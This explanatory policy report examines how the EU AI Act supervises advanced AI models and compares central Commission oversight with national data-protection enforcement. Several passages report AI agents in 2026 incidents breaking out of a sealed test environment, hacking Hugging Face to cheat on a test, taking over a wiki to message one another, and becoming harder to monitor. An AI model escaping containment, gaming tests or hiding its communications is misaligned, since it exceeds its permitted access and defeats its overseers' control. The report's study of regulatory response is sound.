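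National agencies still have to negotiate access themselves or go through ENISA, and The Next Web expected many to want direct access. A "Blueprint" due by the end of 2026 under the Action Plan will offer only guidance on which European bodies should get access and what to do if a provider or a foreign government withdraws it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, described the whole plan as mostly recommendations.

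### A core function or a gap

The case for the exclusion is that spying and counter-terrorism need secrecy, and that voters hold their own government responsible when either fails. A service that had to open its AI tools to a supervisor in Brussels would risk revealing its methods, and allies might share less intelligence with it. Estonia gave AI used by intelligence agencies as its example of what the Act should not cover.

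Security services can do some of the greatest harm with AI, but the AI Act's bans do not apply when they use it for national security. An intelligence agency could run a social-scoring system for that purpose without breaching the Act. It would still be bound by its national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exemption for national security. But courts usually review surveillance after it has begun, while the Act requires checks before a high-risk system reaches its user. Malta's proposal for public consultation and impact assessments would have kept some control in advance, but with a loss of secrecy that few governments would accept.

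The objection carries less weight for advanced models, because the AI Office can test any of them on the EU market, including for the abilities that most worry the security services. But it lacks the knowledge those services have. A service that exploits a model's hacking skills has a reason to keep quiet about them, much as it would about a software flaw it was using. Article 4(2) does not stop a government from warning the AI Office that a model is dangerous without saying how it found out.

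## Oversight of advanced models since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to make the developers of advanced models answer questions, open their models to testing and change their practices. By 6 December it had publicly used only its power to demand answers. Many of its questions followed from an incident that July, when models that OpenAI was testing hacked into another AI company.

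### Staff and money in August

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Two days later, a Commission official gave slightly different figures to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*: 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the whole AI Office. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI said about 35 people were working on enforcement and wanted them to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

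On 31 July, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office. Soares reported more precisely that the Commission had proposed 38 more posts, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so the recruits could hardly have helped with that summer's cases. The Commission's Omnibus proposal also implied 38 extra staff. If these are the same posts, they are meant mainly for supervising AI systems, not advanced models.

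In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help for the AI Office in testing models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The Hugging Face break-in

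Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents behind the attack were its own (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). The agents had run on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased OpenAI model during an internal test.

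The agents were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment. Stan reports that they used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that they stayed there for about four days.

Hugging Face published its own account, a 23-page report, in late July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI did not publish its 38-page technical report until 26 August. It worked on the report with the security company CrowdStrike and two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed on 31 July that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

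### What OpenAI had to report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of an advanced model to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaching it until August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that models already on the market by August 2025 have a transitional period, but GPT-5.6 is too recent to qualify.

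The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Hacking a company counts if, for example, it does serious enough damage to property, but it is not itself on the list. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific. It gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

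Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. One reason for doubt is that the duties apply only to models placed on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released.

Because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was involved, OpenAI could not easily argue that the whole incident fell outside the Act. It would have had a good argument if the unreleased model had acted alone, because the Act's obligations depend on a model being placed on the market. A national supervisor applying the same text would have faced the same gap.

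### Who learned of it, and when

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The date of OpenAI's report does not seem to be public. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had heard about the hack from a company's blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

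A Commission official gave reporters a different account on 31 July, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public. The official was in a better position than Benifei to know what the Commission had received, but "before" could mean a week or an hour. Members of Parliament would not normally see a confidential report to the AI Office, so Benifei's complaint may be wrong about the Commission but still hold for the rest of the EU.

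On either account the AI Office depended on what the companies told it. Until 2 August it could not demand more information. On 1 August the Commission was still only in talks with the two companies, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

No public account shows that OpenAI informed any national authority. Article 55 required this only "as appropriate", and it was not obvious which member state to tell, because Hugging Face is based in the United States. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that other reporting duties run in parallel, including one that requires a final report within a month, regardless of whether a person or an AI carried out the attack. Hugging Face was then still checking whether the intruders had reached its partners' or customers' data.

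The division of powers would matter more if the victim were European. If the agents had broken into a hospital in Lyon, for example, the hospital would report the attack to French authorities under cybersecurity law, while OpenAI would report its model's behaviour to the AI Office. The French authorities would know which records the agents had opened, and the AI Office would know why the test environment had failed. Article 55 does not specify who decides whether it is "appropriate" for OpenAI to inform the French authorities as well. For high-risk AI systems, the reports will go to national authorities instead, as Hunton explains.

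### The first requests for information

According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. This is consistent with an article Euractiv published on 26 August, in which Commissioner Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The summary of Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, gives 29 August, but according to the full text, that was the day Virkkunen confirmed the requests.

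Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Some of them developed what she called the most advanced models, but the Commission had left out others with whom it had been in close contact for months. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those asked. Euractiv put the question to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, but none replied immediately.

The Commission asked developers how they protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Mätzler, providers of advanced models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

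More than 30 companies received separate letters about copyright. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Judging by the number of companies, the first use of the new powers was therefore probably more about copyright than about large-scale risks.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company that doesn't answer one does not risk an immediate fine, but the Commission can send a second request and fine a company that ignores it, as Euractiv explains. This makes the procedure slower than the text of the Act suggests, although a company under this much public attention has other reasons to reply.

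### Incidents that outsiders uncovered

Two more OpenAI incidents became public in September after outside researchers wrote about them. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, written about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

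Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. The Next Web quotes the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirming that a report had arrived but refusing to say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it, which may have meant that OpenAI had not done so before the case became public. Without the date of the report, outsiders cannot check whether the company met the "without undue delay" standard.

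The other incident concerned RubyGems, an online software registry. Researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that the company could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

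Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly. That reading may well be legally correct, because the Act's definition depends on harm and nobody has shown that the agents caused measurable harm in either case. But a takeover that harms nobody can still be the best early evidence that a developer is losing control of its agents. In mid-September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting, which leaves the company to decide what is worth reporting.

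### From warnings to possible investigations

The Commission's public tone hardened in September. At a press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said it was high time for the developers "to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) quotes Regnier's reminder that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, and notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

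On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. Virkkunen confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had first found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests were new, because Virkkunen had listed the same subjects in August.

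Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reported that lawyers disputed this. An information request does not settle the point, because the Commission can decide later whether a particular rule applied.

Uuk reports that the Commission put further questions to both companies in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works, so a model that shows less of its reasoning is harder for both its developer and the AI Office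 to supervise.

The questions about changed practices may also help the Commission avoid a timing problem. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in early July, before the rules on fines applied, so a fine for that alone could be challenged as retroactive. A case about how OpenAI has secured and monitored its models since August would avoid that objection.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing Bloomberg, it added that formal investigations could open as early as December. By 6 December the Commission had not announced any formal evaluation of a model, order to a developer or fine under the rules on general-purpose models, though it may have tested models without announcing it.

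### Complaints about pace and resources

In July, before the Commission's powers began, researchers and civil-society groups urged it in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation helped to write the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's response to the Hugging Face hack as silence.

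According to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's political group, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. The same issue of the newsletter summarises a *New York Times* investigation, which blamed shortages of staff and money and reported that the AI Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs.

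In November three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state or government. The researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing power a company has used.

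The Commission has responded that it is already enforcing the Act. Regnier told reporters in September that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper", and Virkkunen said in Dublin that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps". Before the powers took effect, an official had told Soares that the Office planned to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Four months of letters are consistent with both enforcement and dialogue. The Commission has not publicly explained why it has not yet opened a formal evaluation.

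A shortage of staff plausibly explains some of the slow pace, but not all of it, because writing to two companies takes few people. Testing their models and checking their accounts takes many more. OpenAI needed five weeks and three outside organisations to produce its technical report, and the AI Office would have to do similar work with a safety team of about 40, who also have to monitor every other advanced model.

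Political caution may also have played a part. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The *New York Times* reported that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had yet to decide whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical consequences. There is no public evidence that such caution delayed the OpenAI or Anthropic cases.

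The companies' secrecy did more than the division of powers to keep information from the authorities. OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki before anyone in Brussels appears to have known, and a national supervisor would have depended on the company just as much for information. But the division of powers did prevent national authorities from opening their own cases while the Commission was still reading the companies' replies in December.

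## Arguments for and against central supervision of advanced models

It is impossible to know how national authorities would have handled the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, but the EU has tried both national and central supervision of other large technology companies. In data protection, one national authority has led each cross-border case since 2018, and for most of the biggest American and Chinese companies that has been Ireland's. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has supervised the largest online platforms since 2023.

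### Data protection under a lead authority

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that a lead authority must send the other authorities a draft decision. If one of them raises a "relevant and reasoned objection", the lead authority must amend the draft or let the European Data Protection Board settle the dispute.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), Ireland opened an inquiry in December 2018 into how WhatsApp informed people about its use of their data, and circulated a draft decision two years later. National data protection authorities disagreed over the draft, and the Board settled the dispute. In August 2021 Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million, although its draft had proposed no more than €50 million. WhatsApp sued the Board, but the General Court refused to hear the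 case. In February 2026 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and sent the case back. By then, the EU courts had spent over four years deciding whether WhatsApp could sue, and had not ruled on whether it broke the law.

The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a list last updated in April 2026, shows €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, of which Ireland has collected about €20 million. Eleven of the 13 fines on large platforms are under appeal, and they make up more than 99% of the total. The inquiry numbers seem to include the year and month each case opened. If so, the ten platform cases with such numbers took between 19 months and just over six years, with a median of about three years.

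A reform should shorten the first stage. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement* records that it was published in December 2025, and MLex's *Rules to speed up cross-border enforcement of EU's GDPR data law* reports that it applies from 2 April 2027. It gives authorities 15 months to investigate, up to 12 more in complex cases, and 12 months for simple ones, according to Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*. But the law firm Arthur Cox notes that the limit for simple cases covers only the period up to the draft decision. Disputes and appeals take additional time.

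Ireland's record on data protection is an imperfect guide to how a national authority would supervise advanced models. Data protection law covers almost every organisation that holds personal data, and the Irish regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025. It ended the year with 295 staff and 87 open inquiries, 53 of them cross-border. A lead authority for advanced models would supervise only a handful of companies, but it would have to run difficult technical tests, and few of Ireland's inquiries have required similar work.

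### The Commission's record on large platforms

Jóźwiak (2025) writes in *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* that lawmakers centralised the strictest part of the Digital Services Act to avoid the fragmentation and inertia of data protection enforcement. Only the Commission can enforce the duties on large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term the AI Act also uses for advanced models.

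The Commission opened its case against the social network X on 18 December 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X on 5 December 2025, 718 days after the case opened. This was the first such decision under the law, according to PBS News' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). The preliminary findings concerned paid "verified" badges, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, issues that Jóźwiak considers relatively simple compared with the duties on systemic risk.

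The table compares three Irish cases with the three fines that the European Commission had listed by July 2026. The opening dates for Meta and TikTok come from their inquiry numbers.

| Case | Supervisor | Opened | Decided | Months | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information to users | Ireland | December 2018 | August 2021 | 32 | €225 million |
| Meta, 2018 data breach | Ireland | October 2018 | December 2024 | 74 | €251 million |
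| TikTok, transfers to China | Ireland | September 2021 | April 2025 | 43 | €530 million |
| X | Commission | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 | €120 million |
| Temu | Commission | October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 | €200 million |
| AliExpress | Commission | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | €550 million |

The Commission has been faster, but the comparison overstates its lead because its slowest cases have not finished. For example, it opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and did not issue preliminary findings on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026, 31 months later (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

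The Commission can also act quickly. On 22 April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later and made the withdrawal binding in August. The Commission has closed other matters by agreement too, including one in late November 2026, when it accepted Meta's commitments to simplify reporting illegal content (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

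The AI Office has fewer advantages than the Commission's platform team, which can inspect company premises and impose fines of up to 6% of turnover, whereas the maximum for models is 3%. Platforms also pay a fee towards their own supervision, while the AI Office depends on the EU budget. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission hired 51 people for the Digital Services Act in 2024 alone, more than the AI Office's whole safety team. Much of the evidence about platforms, such as advertisements, is also public, while developers usually hold the evidence about how their models behave in testing.

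### Arguments for one supervisor

A single supervisor spares developers 27 parallel inquiries. Defenders of national supervision can reply that a lead national authority does the same, as when WhatsApp faced one inquiry under the GDPR. But consulting the other authorities added eight months between Ireland's draft decision and the fine. It also led to two decisions that WhatsApp could challenge, Ireland's in the Irish courts and the European Data Protection Board's in the EU courts. A developer fined by the Commission can challenge the fine only in the EU courts.

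However, a single supervisor prevents duplication only under the law it enforces. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the AI chatbot on X, in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act. In February, The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) reported that the Irish regulator had begun its own investigation under data protection law.

Pooling scarce experts in one office also lets them compare developers, as the AI Office could do with the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of July 2026. The EU could pool experts without giving the Commission exclusive powers, but each of the 27 national supervisors would still need the test results. Results that show how to misuse a model are dangerous if leaked, and every additional office that holds them makes a leak more likely.

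A central supervisor also stops companies from choosing a lenient state. Under a lead-authority rule, a company picks its regulator by choosing where to put its EU base, and governments compete for the jobs and taxes it brings. Ireland is the main base of 11 of the 20 providers on the European Commission's list of very large platforms and search engines. Ireland's €4 billion in fines makes it harder to show that it has been lenient, but other authorities pushed up some of the largest. The European Data Protection Board's ruling multiplied the WhatsApp fine, and in 2023 the Board made Ireland fine Meta €1.2 billion when the Irish draft had proposed no fine. Ireland's €530 million decision against TikTok, by contrast, went through by consensus. On this evidence, a lead authority needs a strong board above it, which the AI Act does not provide.

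The last argument for central supervision is that a regulator needs leverage over foreign companies that can afford long lawsuits and have their own government's support. A body that can close a market of 27 states has more leverage than a regulator from one state. TikTok backed down within two days in 2024, which fits this argument, but one case proves little, and Irish decisions also apply across the EU. Leverage also doesn't ensure that a company answers truthfully, and the Commission could receive a wrong answer as easily as a national regulator. TikTok told the Irish inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some there.

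The strongest objection to the argument that a central regulator would carry more weight is that it would also be an obvious target for pressure from foreign governments. Supporters reply that a national regulator would be an easier target. Ireland depends heavily on American companies for jobs and tax revenue, while the Commission negotiates trade for the whole EU.

### Arguments against one supervisor

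If only one body may act, a shortage of staff or political pressure will sometimes mean that nobody does. Jóźwiak makes this case about the Digital Services Act. Anonymous sources had indicated that the Commission would fine X by the summer of 2025, but that summer the EU reached a trade deal with the United States and the Commission issued no fine. Jóźwiak concluded that centralisation was arguably becoming a weakness, because the Commission is political rather than independent. The Commission fined X nine days after the article appeared. Jóźwiak also reports that independent auditors often cited the Commission's open investigations as a reason to skip the most contentious duties, so a slow case can reduce scrutiny by others.

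National regulators also stall, even without American pressure. Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in October 2019, completed its reports in March 2021 and sent the health service a draft decision in December 2025. But data protection law, unlike the AI Act's rules on models, provides a way around an inactive lead authority. Any other authority can take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the European Data Protection Board for a binding decision. Norway, which applies the same rules, did this in 2023 over Meta's targeted advertising, and the Board told Ireland to extend the ban across the European Economic Area. The route is narrow, and the Board had refused a similar request from Hamburg about WhatsApp in 2021.

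Another objection is that a supervisor in Brussels may know what a model can do in a laboratory but little about what it does in practice, because the hospitals, police forces and banks that see how people use and misuse models report to national bodies. In data protection, authorities exchange such knowledge constantly, and the Irish regulator received 1,015 formal requests for assistance from its counterparts in 2025. Supporters of central supervision can reply that the most serious risks of advanced models, such as loss of control, are more likely to appear first in the developer's own tests, as they did at OpenAI. That is probably right for loss of control, but the argument is weaker for fraud and cyberattacks, where the first evidence is often a victim's complaint to the local police.

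Separating models from systems also means that different supervisors may oversee the cause of a harm and the harm itself, because a flaw in a model's training can cause harm in a product. The Omnibus closed this gap for most of the model developers' own products, but not for products made by other companies. The usual reply is that any division of oversight creates a gap somewhere. If the AI Office supervised a hospital's software as well as the model, it would be cut off from the inspectors who know the hospital. Because a flaw in a model can still cause harm in a product that someone else supervises, the two supervisors need a duty to share evidence, with deadlines for both.

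States also lose room to experiment. Nobody knows the best way to supervise advanced models, and 27 governments trying different methods might find out sooner than a single supervisor would. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT went offline there until OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks about a month later. Novelli and colleagues point out that no other authority did the same, and use the case to argue for better coordination. One can also read it as an experiment in which one country took the risk and users elsewhere gained some of the safeguards. Italy relied on data protection law, which still applies to AI developers, so the AI Act has not removed that option. Governments can also try out new testing methods through their safety institutes without restricting sales. They have lost the power to set their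 own safety conditions for a model, but this is due more to the common rules than to the choice of supervisor.

### One incident under three arrangements

Suppose that in 2028 an American company with its EU base in Dublin updates an advanced model. A Polish firm has built software agents on the model to run hospitals' computer systems. After the update, agents in Polish and Spanish hospitals lock staff out of patient records, and two patients die. The fault is in the model, so agents that other firms have built on it could do the same.

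Three arrangements can be compared. In the first, lawmakers would copy the data protection rules, including those on urgent measures, and Ireland would lead supervision. In the second, the Commission would supervise models and every product built on them. The third is the present law.

| | Ireland leads | Commission alone | Present split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told | Ireland, by the developer; other authorities share what hospitals report | The AI Office, by the developer and the Polish firm | The AI Office, by the developer; national bodies, by the hospitals |
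| Who can test the model | Ireland, probably with borrowed experts | The AI Office | The AI Office; Polish and Spanish authorities can test only the agents |
| Who can stop it | Ireland across the EU; others for three months at home | The AI Office | The AI Office for the model; national authorities for the agents |
| If the main supervisor does nothing | Other states act at home and go to the Board | Only a lawsuit remains | National authorities can remove products one at a time, but the model stays on sale |

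If Ireland led the case, the outcome would depend on urgent measures, because even the reformed procedure allows 15 months for an investigation, which is too long for a hospital emergency. Poland and Spain could order a halt on the day they learned of the deaths, but hospitals in Austria would remain exposed until Ireland or the Board acted.

If the Commission were the only supervisor, it could see the connection fastest, because one office would receive both the model's test results and the agents' records. It would still need people to visit the hospitals, and in practice these would be the Polish and Spanish inspectors, who would no longer have powers of their own.

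Currently, the Polish authority can give the Polish firm up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw its agents, and can ban them in Poland if the firm refuses. The Spanish authority can do the same in Spain. Neither can act against the model, or against another firm's agents until those agents show a fault. The AI Office can restrict the model, but it has to learn that the model is at fault. The model's developer must report a serious incident once it knows of one. The hospitals would probably tell their national cybersecurity authorities first, and the Polish firm must report under the AI Act only if its product counts as high-risk, which hospital IT software may not. Somebody therefore has to put the evidence together, and no body has a clear duty to do so.

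### Proposed remedies

The German AI Association (2026), an industry body, proposed that the AI Office mediate when national authorities interpret the same provision differently. Authorities would have to consult the Office, which would have to issue a binding or advisory opinion by a deadline. The Commission can already decide disputes over a national ban on a dangerous system, but this proposal would also cover disagreements that arise before any ban. It would help firms that sell AI systems in several countries but do little for advanced models, which have only one supervisor and so no conflicting interpretations.

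Advisory opinions from the Commission raise no legal difficulty, and lawmakers could make them binding by amending the AI Act, without changing the treaties. But Article 16 TFEU requires independent authorities to control compliance with data protection rules. Where such an authority supervises police AI, a binding opinion might conflict with its independence, so lawmakers would probably have to exempt the authority.

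Novelli and colleagues suggest a central coordination hub for the EU bodies with a stake in AI, such as the medicines agency and the data protection board. The hub would address the hospital problem more directly than mediation if its members had to share evidence. It would not need a treaty change either.

A separate agency would address Jóźwiak's complaint about political pressure, but it would still be one body with exclusive powers and could be just as short of staff. Novelli and colleagues add that the agency risks isolating itself by dealing only with "pure AI" to limit its workload and ignoring products that combine AI with other technology. An agency would probably need a treaty change only if it had open-ended discretion to remove models from the market or the guaranteed independence of the European Central Bank.

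Joint teams would bring national knowledge into central cases. The European Central Bank supervises each large bank through a team of its own staff and national supervisors, and the AI Office could do the same for each leading developer. It could start by borrowing national experts on secondment, which needs no new law. An amendment to the Act, without treaty change, could then give national members a right to see the file and oblige the AI Office to include them. But small states have few experts to spare, and experts from security agencies may not be free to share what they know. Joint teams would also have no effect if the Commission decided not to open a case.

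Letting member states act when the Commission does not is the only one of these proposals that deals with that problem. EU law already contains versions of this right. Under the Digital Services Act, the state where a very large platform has its main base may enforce the ordinary duties, but not those on systemic risk, if the Commission has not opened proceedings for the same infringement. Article 114 TFEU provides that internal market laws should, where appropriate, let states take provisional measures for reasons such as public security or health, subject to EU control. Lawmakers could therefore add such a clause to the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models without a treaty change.

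The main danger is that governments would use the clause for political reasons or issue conflicting orders. Lawmakers could limit each order to three months and to the state's own territory, and require evidence of a serious risk. They would also have to decide what happens if the Commission does not review an order in time. They could copy the Article 79 default for AI systems, so that the Commission would have to object to stop a national ban from spreading to other member states.
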